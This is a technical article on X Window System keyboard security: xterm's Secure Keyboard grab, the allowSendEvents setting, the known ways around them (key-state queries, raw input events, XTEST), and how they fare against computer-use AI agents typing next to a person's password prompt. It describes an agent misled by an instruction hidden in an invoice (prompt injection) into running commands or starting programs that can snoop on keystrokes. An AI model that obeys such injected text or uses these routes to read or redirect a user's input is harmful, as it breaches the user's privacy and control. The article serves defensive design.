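# Isolating an AI agent's keyboard input with the X Window System's Secure Keyboard and SendEvents controls

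## How X delivers keystrokes, and what an agent must be kept from doing

The X Window System, usually called X or X11, draws windows and distributes keyboard and mouse input on many Unix and Linux desktops. One of its programs is xterm, a terminal emulator that gives a person a window for typing commands. The *xterm* manual describes two controls that protect typed input. Secure Keyboard tries to direct every keystroke to a single xterm window, and the SendEvents setting determines whether xterm accepts or discards keystrokes forged by other programs.

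Both controls address an old concern about prying or rogue programs on a shared screen. Computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a graphical interface by viewing screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes, raise that concern in a new form. Whether xterm's controls can stop such an agent from reading what a person types, or from typing where it should not, depends on how X delivers keystrokes from the keyboard to programs and how little it requires of a program before letting it take part in that process.

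### The path of a key press

On an X desktop, one program, the X server, controls the screen, keyboard and mouse. Every other graphical program is a client, which connects to the server, asks it to draw things and receives input from it. Scheifler's *X Window System Protocol*, the standard that defines the messages between client and server, uses a stricter definition in which each connection is a client, so a program with two connections is two clients. The server, its screens and its input devices together make up a display. Clients ask the server to create windows, which nest inside one another and ultimately inside a root window that covers the whole screen. The server tells clients what has happened by sending events, which are 32-byte messages reporting, for example, that a key went down or that part of a window needs redrawing.

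When a person presses the letter k in a terminal, the kernel, the core of the operating system, gets the signal first. According to the Wayland project, which develops a successor to X, the kernel then translates the keyboard's own format into a common Linux one and passes the result to the X server through a driver. The server works out which window the key press belongs to, then passes it on to every client that has asked for key events there. The terminal receives a KeyPress event, which contains a number between 8 and 255 for the key, the state of Shift and the other modifier keys, a time in milliseconds and the position of the pointer, but no letter. The server stores a table relating key numbers to symbols but does not use it directly, so the terminal looks up the number itself to get k.

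The X server chooses which window receives a keystroke in two steps. It first searches upward from the window under the pointer, through the enclosing windows, until it finds one on which some client has asked for key events. It then compares that window with the input focus, which is normally a window chosen to receive typing. If the window it found is the focus window or is inside it, that window gets the event. Otherwise the server reports the event to the focus window, so a person can type in a terminal while the pointer rests over a web browser. A client can also set the focus to nothing, in which case the server discards all keystrokes until a new focus window is chosen.

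Any client may move the focus by sending a SetInputFocus request. Usually the window manager does this when a person clicks on a window, but the window manager is itself a client and the protocol does not reserve the job for it. In Scheifler's words, the protocol should provide "mechanism, not policy". The target window must be viewable, and the request must not carry an out-of-date timestamp. The errors that Scheifler lists for the request all concern faulty arguments, and none is a refusal for lack of permission.

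Listening is just as open. A client can ask for key events on a window that another client created, and the server will then deliver the same k to both without notifying the terminal. Another request returns the up-or-down state of every key on the keyboard and doesn't take a window as an argument. The focus therefore determines where a keystroke is meant to go, but not which other clients can detect it.

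### Admission to a display

Because clients can do so much to one another, it matters which programs are allowed to connect. To open a connection, a program sends the server version numbers, the name of an authorization method and the data that method needs. The server accepts the connection, refuses it or requires further negotiation. The core protocol doesn't specify which authorization methods to use. OpenBSD's *Xsecurity* manual page describes five, including a list of trusted machines and the "magic cookie", which matters most here.

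The cookie is a hard-to-guess 128-bit shared secret. When a person logs in, the login program xdm generates a new cookie and gives it to both the server and the person's account. A client sends the cookie with its connection request, and the server accepts the connection if the cookie matches its own copy. Accounts and file permissions determine which programs can get the cookie. This is safer than a list of trusted machines, which admits everyone who can run a program on a listed machine. But the cookie controls only whether a program may connect, not what it may do afterwards.

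The X Window System manual for xterm warns that any process with access to the display can manipulate it in ways the user might not anticipate. The process can even send events to other applications' windows or grab the keyboard, which means requesting that all key events go to it. The cookie does not change this. The manual says the SendEvents setting gives some protection against tampering, but adds that "guarding against a snooper is harder" and recommends "a better authorization mechanism than is provided by X" for passwords. This advice comes before the manual's instructions for using xterm's own Secure Keyboard feature.

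Boston University's *Why Does It Matter if I Failed the Test?* is written for people whose X servers turned out to accept connections from anywhere on the internet. It warns that anyone who can connect can open and close windows, view the contents of existing ones, log keystrokes including passwords, and inject keystrokes and clicks. A connected program could record everything while changing only the colour of a single pixel on the screen. The page is concerned with remote intruders, but a program that the desktop's owner started on purpose has the same powers.

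X's developers have long treated the problem in these terms. Wiggins (1996), in *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns*, sets authorization aside and tries to assess what harm a malicious client could do once connected. Packard, in *Securing X*, divides the exposed surface into input, output and cut-and-paste, and identifies two dangers for input, monitoring events and synthesizing them. Packard also lists simple fixes, such as delivering events only to the window's owner and disabling the testing extensions by default, but notes that they break accessibility.

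The openness has lasted partly because some programs depend on it. An on-screen keyboard has to type into other programs' windows, and some assistive software has to follow what happens there. A computer-use agent needs much the same access, so the openness that makes X hard to secure also makes it easy to run an agent on. The SECURITY extension, added in 1996, is an exception to the all-or-nothing rule because it can mark some clients as untrusted and restrict them. A client that connects with an ordinary cookie is trusted.

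### How an agent sees and types

The model behind a computer-use agent relies on a separate program to connect to the display. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current developer documentation for operating a desktop with Claude models, describes how the two interact. The developer's program sends the model a task and a set of 17 actions it may request, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a position, scrolling, typing a string and pressing a key combination. The model requests one or more actions, and the program carries them out in order and returns the results, including a new picture of the screen. The model uses that picture to choose its next actions. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting an action, or when the program reaches its limit on rounds.

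OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives an example with the same division of labour. A model fills in a five-section conference registration form, with text fields, menus and checkboxes, on a Linux desktop in a rented sandbox. A thin adapter turns each action the model requests into a call to the sandbox. The demonstration allows up to 50 turns.

On X, agents often send keystrokes through a small utility called xdotool. The sample code in an OpenAI set-up guide translates the model's clicks and keystrokes into xdotool calls on a named display. *How to Automate GUIs with Computer Use*, a guide for the open-source agent gptme, instructs Linux users to install xdotool for input and scrot for screenshots. According to Debian's *xdotool* manual page, xdotool simulates keyboard and mouse activity through XTEST, an X extension made for that purpose, and through other functions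 of the standard X library. By default it types into the current window, "as if you had typed it". It can also search for windows by title, move and close them, and shift the focus between them.

The input tool does all of this as an ordinary client. It connects to the server, passes the same admission check as a terminal or a web browser, and makes requests that any other client could make. X has no separate permission for operating the desktop on somebody's behalf. According to the gptme instructions, a Mac user must also grant the terminal permission for screen recording and accessibility, whereas a Linux user only has to install two packages.

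The typing action in the loop specifies text but no destination, which causes much of the trouble on a shared desktop. Anthropic defines the action as typing at the current keyboard focus, and explains that the model may plan a click, some typing and a screenshot as a single batch, in which the text goes into whatever the click has focused. The model gets no screenshot between the click and the typing. In the practice exercise that opens OpenAI's set-up guide, the driver guards against misplaced focus by focusing the text editor before every action and refusing any input other than one fixed note, Select All and Save. The guide still tells the person to wait until the run has finished before typing in that desktop again.

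### A password and a spreadsheet

Anthropic's reference implementation gives the agent a virtual display inside a container, where nobody else is typing. According to the documentation, a developer can also connect the agent to an existing display, where xterm's controls might matter.

A person at a Linux desktop running X might be typing a remote machine's password at a program's prompt in an xterm window, with the characters hidden, while an agent copies invoice amounts into a spreadsheet in the next window. Both windows are on the same display, and the agent's input tool could connect to it because the person started the agent from the same session. The person and the agent share one pointer and one input focus.

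Keystrokes can go to the wrong window without anyone intending harm. For example, the agent may click on a spreadsheet cell to type an amount, but the person clicks on the terminal before it starts typing, and the digits land in the password prompt. Or the person may be halfway through typing the password when the agent clicks on the spreadsheet. The remaining characters then appear in a cell in plain text, and the next screenshot carries them to the company that runs the model, even though no program eavesdropped on the keyboard.

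An agent that causes accidents of this kind is only making mistakes, and its makers say to expect some. Anthropic warns that Claude may give the wrong coordinates for a click, sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and may need several attempts at complex spreadsheet operations. Each new attempt means more clicking and typing. The agent is also slower than a person, so the user has more time to change the focus after the agent takes the screenshot it is relying on.

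An agent can also be misled by text on the screen that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in a webpage or an image even against the user's wishes. The company trains its models to resist these attacks and runs classifiers on the screenshots, but still advises isolating the agent from sensitive data. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide tells developers to treat screenshots, emails, PDFs and other third-party content as untrusted, and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. In the example, one of the invoices might contain an instruction to go to the terminal and enter a command.

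How far a misled agent can go depends on what else it has access to. Anthropic's 17 actions let the model see the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, but none of them reports which keys a person is pressing. According to the documentation, however, Claude typically uses a command-line tool alongside them. If that tool runs inside the person's own session, the agent can start other programs, and any of those may become an X client able to do everything on Boston University's list. A safeguard that works only if the agent doesn't try to get around it may be good enough against mistakes, but it protects much less well against an agent that is following instructions in an invoice.

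### Four goals

The person in the example might want four separate things, and a control can secure one of them while leaving the others open.

One requirement is privacy, which means the agent cannot read the person's keystrokes, either through the model's own actions or through any program the agent can start. As the half-typed password shows, privacy can fail through a screenshot as easily as through the keyboard.

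Another requirement is confinement: the agent's keystrokes must not reach windows outside its task. Confinement is independent of privacy, because a program can listen to keystrokes without typing any, and an agent can type an invoice amount into a password prompt without learning the password.

Attribution means being able to tell the agent's input from the person's. With it, a terminal could refuse the agent's typing, or a log could show who entered a command. X offers little support for this, because a KeyPress event has no field that identifies the device or program behind it. The only hint is a bit that the server sets when a client uses the SendEvent request to send the event to another client's window. Keystrokes simulated through XTEST do not use SendEvent, so the bit is not set for them.

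The last goal is control, meaning that the person can always take back the keyboard and the pointer. A shared display doesn't guarantee this, because a client can grab either device and can even make the server stop processing every other client's requests until it releases the server. Scheifler says such grabs are in general not intended for normal applications, but this is guidance for programmers that the server does not enforce.

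## Guarding a password with Secure Keyboard

If the agent clicks on the spreadsheet while the person is typing a password, the click can move the input focus and send the rest of the password to the spreadsheet. Secure Keyboard prevents this. While it is on, xterm receives every keystroke, whichever window has the focus. xterm does this with one core protocol request, GrabKeyboard, and most of the feature's strengths and weaknesses follow from how the X server handles that request.

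### The keyboard grab

A client that sends a GrabKeyboard request names a window, the grab window, to receive the keystrokes. Once the server accepts the request, it reports all further key events only to that client, according to Debian's manual page for *XGrabKeyboard*, the library function that sends the request. Other clients that had asked for key events on the terminal's window, as X normally allows, stop receiving them. The grabbing client gets both key presses and key releases, even if it had not asked for them before. If it has several windows, it can have events reach them in the usual way or have them all go to the grab window.

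Only one client can hold the keyboard at a time, since two clients cannot both be the sole recipient. The server refuses a grab in four situations:

- Another client already holds the keyboard.
- The grab window is not viewable.
- Another client's grab has frozen the keyboard, which means that the server is storing keystrokes to deliver later.
- The request's timestamp is earlier than the last grab or later than the server's own clock.

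None of these depends on which program is asking, so any connected client can take the keyboard.

A grab has no time limit and normally lasts until the client releases it, but the server also releases it if the grab window stops being viewable. Nye (1994), in *XLIB Programming Manual, Rel. 5, Third Edition*, adds that the server releases the grab when the client's connection closes, so a program that crashes does not keep the keyboard. GrabKeyboard does not capture the pointer, which has a separate grab request.

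### Using it in xterm

The X Window System manual for xterm recommends turning the mode on before the password prompt appears. In the running example, the person chooses Secure Keyboard from xterm's menu before starting the program that will ask for the remote machine's password. If the grab succeeds, xterm swaps its text and background colours. If it fails, xterm rings the bell and leaves the colours unchanged. Once the colours have swapped, the person starts the program, checks that the prompt appears in the new colours and types the password. The person then turns Secure Keyboard off from the same menu, and the colours change back.

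This order of steps guards against spoofing, which Wiggins defines as one client mimicking another in the hope that the user will treat it as the real one. A hostile program could draw a window that looks like the terminal, with a password prompt, and place it over the real one. When the real xterm grabs the keyboard, only its own colours reverse, so a prompt that then appears in the reversed colours probably comes from the program the person has just started.

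The manual tells the user to be "very suspicious" if the colours do not change. The cause may be harmless, such as another program holding the keyboard, but the user should not type the password either way. As a further check, the user can reopen the menu and look for a check mark beside Secure Keyboard.

These signs are useful but not conclusive. xterm's ordinary reverse-video option produces the same colours, so the person has to watch for the change itself. A determined spoofer could imitate even that, and the manual's stated aim is only to "minimize the probability of spoofing". In 1996, Wiggins proposed a stronger safeguard, a window that no other client could cover, in which a separate security program would show whether the client receiving input was trusted. xterm's sign appears in an ordinary window, which another client can cover.

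A terminal may show the check mark even when it hasn't secured the keyboard. Breton (2001), in *gnome-terminal bug? in handling of "secure keyboard" feature*, described putting one terminal into secure mode and then trying the same in gnome-terminal. The second grab should have failed, but gnome-terminal gave no error and displayed its check mark. In the same situation, xterm beeped and kept its colours.

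Secure Keyboard also switches itself off if the person minimises the xterm window or something else removes it from the screen, because the server then releases the grab. The same happens if someone starts a window manager that puts a frame and title bar around each window. xterm restores its colours and rings the bell, and the next keystroke goes wherever the focus is. Someone looking at the keyboard while typing a hidden password has only the bell as a warning.

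### What other clients can still learn

According to the manual, the procedure only lets the user know which window is accepting the keystrokes, but xterm cannot ensure that no other process with access to the display is also observing them. The grab changes where the server delivers key events, but X provides other ways to monitor the keyboard.

One of these is a request that lets any client read the up-or-down state of every key. The server replies directly instead of sending a key event, so a grab does not block it. A client that repeats the request often enough can work out what a person types. Wiggins classed this as theft, and also noted that the server reports the state of the keyboard to a window when the pointer enters it, even if that window does not have the focus.

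The X input extension, which gives clients more detailed access to input devices, also lets an application bypass the keyboard grab and X's other, limited security features, according to the xterm manual. The extension's specification, *The X Input Extension 2.x* (Hutterer, Stone and Douglas, 2009), has gone through several versions. Since version 2.1 (December 2011), the server has sent "raw" events, which report a device's activity directly, regardless of any grab, so a client that receives them during a grab is using the extension as its designers intended.

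The grab also does not stop anyone with access to the display from reading the screen, as Zawinski (2002) pointed out in *X-windows security in Gnome*. A prompt that hides its characters reveals little, but a recovery code displayed as the person types it would appear in the agent's next screenshot. Zawinski, who maintained a screen-locking program, thought that one more way to read the keyboard made little difference when a connected client had so many other attacks available, and saw access to the display as the real security boundary.

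### A limitation known since the 1990s

Passwaters (1989), in *DECterm and Secure Keyboard*, told other users that Secure Keyboard set up a secure connection between window and keyboard, which made it much harder for an ordinary user to intercept a password. This was partly right, because the grab cuts off clients that rely on receiving key events. But programmers knew of the gap by November 1994, according to Weimer (2005), in *Reminder*. In 1996, Wiggins proposed that the server report every key as up whenever a trusted client had the focus. The SECURITY extension offers this protection against clients marked as untrusted.

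The manual changed later. In March 2004, Coopersmith (2004), in *xterm man page is misleading about "Secure Keyboard"*, reported that the manual's security section would make readers think xterm could protect them from programs that used X to record keystrokes. A patch dated that May proposed a blunt warning that other programs could still check the state of the keyboard and that the mode gave no real security. The manual now has the milder sentence about processes that might be observing, though the menu entry is still called Secure Keyboard.

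Weimer quoted that sentence in 2005 and complained that developers of other programs still seemed to think a grab prevented eavesdropping. Weimer argued that manuals for ordinary users should stop implying that a trusted program can safely share a display with an untrusted one.

Some developers used grabs with no such expectation. PolicyKit, a Linux framework for deciding whether a user may perform an administrative task, grabbed the keyboard for its password dialog. Zeuthen (2008), in *Pointer grabs causing accessibility issues! Why not deprecate them?*, explained that the purpose was to stop people from accidentally typing a password into a chat program. If the dialog failed to get the grab in ten tries, it went ahead without one, which makes sense for preventing accidents but would be reckless if the grab were meant to stop spying.

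In the same discussion, Stone (2008) suggested that the server should return blank answers to two requests, one about the keyboard and one about the pointer, unless the requesting client had the focus and no grab was active. Eamon Walsh, another participant, agreed but listed several other requests that would need similar treatment, including some from extensions. Stone accepted that the same idea should work for two of these and proposed that the server handle pointer history differently, by omitting events that had gone to other clients.

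The question came up again when Daniel Richard G. (2013), in *XQueryKeymap() bypasses security-sensitive keyboard grabs*, asked the X.Org project, which maintains the X server, to fix the bypass. The report distinguished two meanings of "secure" entry: keeping a password out of the wrong application, and keeping other clients from capturing it. xterm, PolicyKit and ssh-askpass, a program that asks for SSH passphrases, all grabbed the keyboard, but as far as the reporter knew, none claimed to resist eavesdropping. The reporter therefore filed the matter as an enhancement, with a working demonstration. The case for acting was that the bypass was trivial, that someone had reported it publicly in 1997 without getting a reply, and that Stone had already outlined a fix.

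As a workaround, the reporter considered having ssh-askpass also grab the whole server, which stops the server from processing other clients' requests. This appeared to defeat the key-state query, but it kept the program's own window from displaying correctly.

Coopersmith replied that there was "no such thing as a secure keyboard grab, and never has been". Coopersmith added that any application relying on one for security was mistaken, that the documentation had described the limitation for years, and that the SECURITY extension already provided a solution, but was willing to leave the report open for other developers. Peter Hutterer, who co-wrote the input extension's specification, closed it as something the project would not fix. Hutterer explained that the developers would never have time to make the change, and that closing the report did not mean they did not want it.

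Nobody in this exchange disputed that a client could read the keyboard during a grab. The reporter was right that password programs would benefit from better protection, and the existing extension was little help to a program when all the other clients connected as trusted. But Stone's fix, which was to return blank answers to the older requests, would no longer have been enough by itself, because the input extension had allowed clients to receive raw events during a grab since the end of 2011. In a final comment, the reporter asked whether the fix itself was hard or whether closing every route would be "a wild-goose chase", but the report contains no answer.

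### When the agent's client takes the keyboard

Like xterm, the agent's input tool and any program the agent starts can grab the keyboard. Wiggins listed keyboard grabs as a threat because they deny input to every other client and can capture typing that the user meant for another program. A client can do similar harm by moving the focus to one of its own windows, perhaps without the user noticing, or by moving it repeatedly until normal typing becomes impossible.

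None of this requires special privileges. In *Undermining XGrabKeyboard*, Stone (2008) replied to a user who had found that an ordinary program could grab all input and leave the desktop unresponsive. On the user's Linux machine, even the key combinations for shutting down the X server or switching to a text console stopped working. Stone agreed that these combinations should work even during a grab and thought the change would be fairly small.

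An agent can cause a milder version of this by accident. If its task opens a password dialog that grabs the keyboard, the person can no longer type in the terminal, and trying to turn on Secure Keyboard in xterm fails with a bell. The person can still close the dialog with the mouse, unless the dialog has also grabbed the pointer.

Wiggins proposed a key combination that would break any grab and a status area showing which client was receiving input. Wiggins also suggested that an untrusted client should be able to take the focus only from another untrusted client. The key combination is harder to implement than it looks, because screen lockers also depend on grabs. A locker grabs the keyboard so that a passer-by cannot type into the programs behind it, and a key combination that lets a user break a misbehaving agent's grab would also let the passer-by break the locker's.

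X.Org has had key combinations for breaking grabs. *Screen locking programs on Xorg 1.11* (Weimer, 2012) quotes an older manual that described two, one for releasing active grabs and one for killing the clients that held them. Both were off by default, and the manual warned that they would let users remove a screen locker's grab. Weimer was replying to someone who had found that a combination of this kind worked without being enabled in X server 1.11 and could dismiss a locked screen. The developers then removed the combinations from the default keyboard layout and made them optional again. A person who turns them on to regain control from an agent therefore weakens the machine's screen lock.

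### The password prompt beside a working agent

Suppose the person turns on Secure Keyboard, starts the remote login and has typed half the password when the agent clicks on a spreadsheet cell. Because xterm has grabbed only the keyboard, the click works and the focus moves to the spreadsheet, but the rest of the password still goes to xterm. Without Secure Keyboard, those characters would have gone into the cell and then into a screenshot.

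The agent's typing also goes to xterm, because keystrokes simulated through XTEST follow a grab just as real ones do, so the invoice amount ends up in the password. The grab makes this happen every time the agent types, rather than only when the terminal has the focus. The agent's next screenshot shows an empty cell, so the agent may type the amount again. If the person logs in successfully but forgets to turn Secure Keyboard off, the amounts go to the remote machine's command line, where each press of Return submits one as a command.

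The person should therefore stop the agent before turning on Secure Keyboard and restart it only after turning the mode off. Stopping the agent also prevents it from minimising the terminal to reach the spreadsheet, which would end the grab while the person is still typing the password.

With the agent stopped, the procedure protects well against misdirected typing. It protects much less well if an instruction hidden in an invoice has already led the agent to start another program through its command-line tool. That program may keep running after the agent stops, and a grab does not prevent it from reading the keyboard. xterm would still reverse its colours, because the grab would have succeeded. If the person cannot rule this out, they should type the password on a display that neither the agent nor anything it started can connect to.

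## Refusing forged keystrokes with the SendEvents setting

Secure Keyboard keeps a person's password in the right window, but it also sends the agent's typing there. The person therefore has to stop the agent before typing the password, unless the terminal can recognise and discard the agent's keystrokes. xterm's SendEvents setting lets it discard keystrokes sent through the SendEvent request, but several current agent tools mostly type in a different way, which the setting does not affect.

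### How one program sends another a keystroke

SendEvent is part of the core X protocol, so every X server supports it. A client uses it to compose an event and have the server deliver it to a specified window. According to *XSendEvent*, the reference page for the library function that makes the request, the client can also target the window under the pointer or the one with the input focus. The server normally sends the event to every client that has selected that kind of event on the window. If the sender specifies no kind, the event goes only to the client that created the window.

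The sender fills in the event's details, including the key number, the state of Shift and the other modifiers, the time and the pointer position. The server doesn't check whether they are true. It corrects the event's serial number and sets the top bit of the event's type code to mark the event as sent. The sender can't prevent this, because the server sets the bit whatever the sender wrote in that field.

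A sent event reports a key press without changing the server's record of which keys are down. The server skips the search through windows that decides where a real keystroke goes. It also ignores active grabs, so a sent keystroke can reach the spreadsheet, or xterm itself, while Secure Keyboard is on. SendEvent is attractive for an agent that has to work in the background because the agent's tool can type into a covered window without taking the focus from the person. The reference page lists errors for an invalid value and for a window that does not exist, but none for lack of permission.

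The protocol still needs the SendEvent request. Wiggins says the server should continue to allow it for copying between applications, drag and drop, and certain input methods. These uses depend on ClientMessage events, which carry data between programs and do not represent keys or mouse buttons.

### xterm's setting and its side effects

xterm's name for the setting is allowSendEvents. It is off by default, and while it is off xterm discards any key or mouse-button event that has the mark. The X Window System manual for xterm describes accepting such events as "a very large security hole". Keystrokes in a terminal can form commands, so a client that can type into xterm can do whatever the person could do there, including on a remote machine that the person has logged in to.

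Turning the setting on also disables six groups of control sequences. These are strings of characters that a program running in the terminal prints to change how the terminal behaves. They allow the program to do the following:

- set or query certain colours
- set or query the font
- receive mouse clicks and movements
- ask which characters the function keys send
- change the window's title
- move, resize or query the window.

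All of these except the window operations are normally on, so someone who enables SendEvents may notice the loss. Ordinary coloured text still works, but a program that responds to the mouse inside the terminal stops receiving clicks. The text editor vim can no longer query xterm about its function keys to get an accurate description of the terminal. The manual gives the security hole as the reason for disabling the features, but doesn't explain how they would make it worse. It mentions only that scripts can abuse the window operations.

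Some people have to enable allowSendEvents anyway, because they run xterm inside a Gtk application's window, for example as a terminal pane in an editor. The manual attributes this requirement to a limitation of Gtk, a common toolkit for graphical interfaces. The Gtk program probably receives the person's keystrokes and forwards them to xterm with SendEvent. The mark doesn't identify the sender, so xterm cannot accept the forwarded keystrokes while refusing an agent's. An ordinary xterm window is therefore safer than an embedded one for a person who works beside an agent.

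Another option, colorEvents, controls whether other clients can change xterm's colours through SendEvent, and it is also off by default. Anyone who uses the reversed colours to confirm that Secure Keyboard is on should leave colorEvents off, because a client that could set the text and background colours could reverse them itself.

Weimer (2005), in *A short warning on the X11 Editres protocol*, pointed out that other clients could turn on allowSendEvents through Editres, a protocol built into xterm's toolkit. About five weeks later, patch #203 of 6 July 2005 stopped Editres from changing allowSendEvents or the setting for window operations, according to the xterm changelog.

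### Every program makes its own decision

xterm's refusal protects only xterm. In 1996, Wiggins wrote that clients can detect sent events, "but we cannot assume that they will". The spreadsheet, the web browser and any other terminal on the display may each treat these events differently, and nothing on the screen shows which of them check for the mark.

Wiggins instead proposed that the server ignore a SendEvent request from an untrusted client unless the event was a ClientMessage. Wiggins was not sure that even this exception was safe. The proposal would not restrict an agent whose tool is a trusted client.

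Wiggins also saw that SendEvent could help conceal eavesdropping. A client that intercepted another program's input could forward it with SendEvent, so the program kept working and the person noticed nothing. If the program discards sent events, it appears to stop responding, which at least gives the person a clue. But Wiggins noted that an eavesdropper could instead forward the input through an extension for simulating input.

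Three years later, the GNOME desktop's mailing list discussed whether its terminal should have a Secure Keyboard feature. In *Re: Gnome-terminal: secure keyboard?*, Gettys (1999), whom the xterm manual lists as a contributor to xterm, raised the separate matter of sent events. Gettys argued that a terminal emulator should never trust an event with the mark, because an attacker could otherwise use the terminal to take control of the machine, and that X had the mark for this very reason.

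Dax Kelson objected that this would break Xvoice, a dictation program that typed into other applications by sending them events. Gettys replied that Xvoice needed fixing as soon as possible, because SendEvent was "the wrong mechanism" and XTEST, which was already widely available, was the right one. Scheifler's program a2x used XTEST to type what a person dictated to the DragonDictate speech recogniser.

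Gettys's advice let people dictate into terminals that refused sent events. But it worked only because terminals cannot recognise XTEST input as they can sent events, and any other client could use XTEST too.

### How XTEST simulates a key

Drake writes in *XTEST Extension Protocol* that the extension is for testing the X server completely without anyone at the keyboard or mouse. It was meant to be as small as possible, and Drake explicitly excluded recording and replaying a user's actions because replay has to keep simulated input synchronized with its effects.

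To simulate a key, a client sends the server a request specifying which key to use, whether to press or release it, and how long to wait first. Each request covers a single press or release, so typing a capital K takes four: Shift down, K down, K up and Shift up. None of these requests specifies which window should receive the key. The request does have a window field, but it applies only to pointer movement, where it identifies the screen.

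The server then processes the key "just as if the corresponding input device action had occurred", in Drake's words. If a client has grabbed the keyboard, the server sends the key there; otherwise, it uses the input focus to decide where to send it. A simulated key can also activate a passive grab, a standing request to take over the keyboard when someone presses a particular key. Window managers use passive grabs for shortcuts, so a wrong key combination from an agent might switch workspaces or close a window instead of reaching the spreadsheet.

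The server generates the resulting KeyPress event itself instead of forwarding one written by a client. The event therefore lacks the SendEvent mark, so xterm's setting does not detect it.

The extension can also make a client immune to server grabs, so it can continue making requests while another client has grabbed the server. This further weakens the server grab once considered for ssh-askpass.

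### The case for leaving XTEST unmarked

Testing is one reason to make simulated input behave like real input. If the server or application handled simulated keys differently, a successful test would be weaker evidence of what happens when a person types.

The needs of disabled users are a stronger reason. Someone who types by voice relies on simulated keystrokes to enter commands and passwords. Marking XTEST events would tempt cautious developers to discard them, perhaps in the same terminals and password dialogs that Gettys wanted to protect from SendEvent. Disabling the extension for everyone would cause a similar problem, as Packard acknowledged when he listed fixes that would break accessibility.

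The server cannot distinguish a dictation program from an agent following an instruction in an invoice. Even a single agent might enter amounts correctly one minute and act on hostile text the next.

Frank v Waveren (2005) replied to Weimer's warning that even if no other client could change xterm's allowSendEvents setting, XTEST was available almost everywhere, so people shouldn't run programs with different privileges in one X session. v Waveren thought this was generally best avoided even with the SECURITY extension.

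Weimer also doubted that the security hole was as large as the xterm manual says, and considered it minor at most. That is fair for a display where every client can use XTEST, because a client that xterm refuses can usually get the focus and type there anyway. The refusal is more useful if the person hides XTEST from the agent's client, because SendEvent is part of the core protocol and remains available without the extension. Keeping the default also has no drawback in an ordinary xterm window.

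### Typing an invoice amount beside a password prompt

Suppose the agent has to enter 740 in a spreadsheet cell while the person is typing a password in xterm. The outcome depends on how the agent's tool sends the digits and which of xterm's controls is active. The following table shows the outcome for each control separately.

| Route for the agent's keystrokes | Secure Keyboard on | SendEvents setting off (the default) |
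|---|---|---|
| SendEvent | The grab has no effect, and the digits go to the window that the tool names. | xterm discards any digits sent to it. Other programs may accept them. |
| XTEST | The digits go to xterm, even if the spreadsheet has the focus. | The setting has no effect, and xterm accepts the digits if it has the focus. |

With SendEvent, the tool can send the digits 740 to the spreadsheet while the person's keystrokes continue to go to xterm. If the tool sends them to xterm by mistake, Secure Keyboard does not keep the digits out of the password, but the SendEvents setting does. The two controls therefore work well together, as long as the agent uses SendEvent for all its typing and the spreadsheet accepts those events.

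The result is much worse with XTEST. While Secure Keyboard is on, all three digits go into the password, and the SendEvents setting doesn't block them.

The SendEvents setting would not help keep the password private in any of these cases, because it filters what xterm receives, and a program can read the keyboard without sending xterm anything.

### Which route agent tools take

SendEvent would therefore be the safer choice for an agent working next to a password prompt, but developers have reasons to prefer XTEST.

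Cua makes software for computer-use agents, including a driver that operates Linux applications on behalf of agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Bonacci (2026), in *Inside Linux computer-use*, explains that the driver first looks for controls it can operate through the accessibility interface, and tries X input if the application rejects that. Cua's developers switched keyboard input from SendEvent to XTEST because more applications accepted XTEST input as real. The driver still uses SendEvent when it is the best route available.

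Bonacci's main worry was a driver that reported success without doing anything, since an agent can recover from an error only if it learns about it. SendEvent creates this problem because the return value of *XSendEvent* shows only whether the library could put the event into the right format, not whether the receiving program obeyed it. If an agent sends a command to xterm this way, its tool may report success even though xterm has discarded every key. The agent might find out from its next screenshot, or it might assume the command ran.

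Cua's *Platform support* page sets a stricter standard, counting a feature as supported only if an automated test can observe the result in the application or the desktop itself. On X11, whether the driver can deliver raw input to a background window depends on the application's toolkit. If the toolkit rejects synthetic background events, the driver returns an explicit refusal to the agent. Wiggins could not count on individual programs to refuse synthetic events in 1996, but such refusals are now common enough that Cua plans for them.

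Many other tools rely on xdotool's default method. An agent's typing action usually names no window, so a tool that passes it directly to xdotool types through XTEST, the default. But according to the Arch Linux xdotool manual, if an earlier step has selected windows, xdotool uses the first of those instead of the current window. For commands that name a window, the manual refers readers to a set of notes about SendEvent.

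A contributor to *key "stuck down" after sendevent*, a 2022 discussion on an X.Org mailing list, took a quick look at xdotool's source code and similarly found that it used XTEST if the target window had the focus and SendEvent if it did not. xterm may therefore accept keystrokes from an agent tool at one moment and discard them at another, depending on how the tool's developer calls xdotool and which window has the focus.

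The discussion began with a script that used xdotool to close a document viewer by sending it the letter q. The viewer usually quit before xdotool could send the key release. Sometimes the next window to get the focus, often an xterm, then filled with q's until the user pressed and released another key. The contributor suggested that xdotool might have pressed the key through XTEST and then failed to release it.

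An agent could do the same to the person's terminal by closing a dialog with a keystroke. The server would still record the key as down and keep producing repeats for whichever window had the focus. These repeats have no SendEvent mark, so xterm would accept them. SendEvent cannot cause this accident because it never presses a key.

### Acting without input events

Linux's accessibility interface, AT-SPI, avoids both SendEvent and XTEST. Screen readers use it to find out what an application contains. An application that supports it provides a tree of its windows, buttons, text fields and other controls, with details such as each control's name, role and position. The agent's tool can search the tree for a button called Save and have the application activate it.

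This request travels over D-Bus, a system that Linux programs use to exchange messages. The application receives it and runs its own code for the button, without a key press, a mouse click or an event from the X server. A keyboard grab therefore can't redirect the action, and the SendEvents setting can't discard it.

In the invoice example, the agent might enter 740 in the spreadsheet through the accessibility interface while Secure Keyboard was on. The amount would reach the intended cell without altering the password. Because the request identifies its target control, it is also less likely than an XTEST keystroke to reach the wrong window when the person clicks elsewhere.

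But this works only if the spreadsheet provides the necessary controls and accepts text through them. Bonacci had to handle Qt, Tk and two versions of Gtk each in a different way. Some controls accepted text as an accessibility action. Others first needed focus within their own application, or synthetic events indicating that they had it. Some applications provided a tree but did not let the driver activate anything in it, so the driver had to fall back on X input.

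Accessibility actions also do not stop an agent from leaving its task. The agent's tool can address a control in another application as precisely as one in the spreadsheet, and neither xterm's Secure Keyboard nor its SendEvents setting restricts it. The person may not notice, because the action need not move the pointer or change the focus.

The interface also affects privacy, because it has to let screen readers read an application's text. Chrome, Slack, Discord and other Chromium-based programs normally don't build their full accessibility trees until they detect a screen reader or something similar. When Cua's driver starts, it sends the whole session the same signal a screen reader would, so programs that are already open build their trees without restarting.

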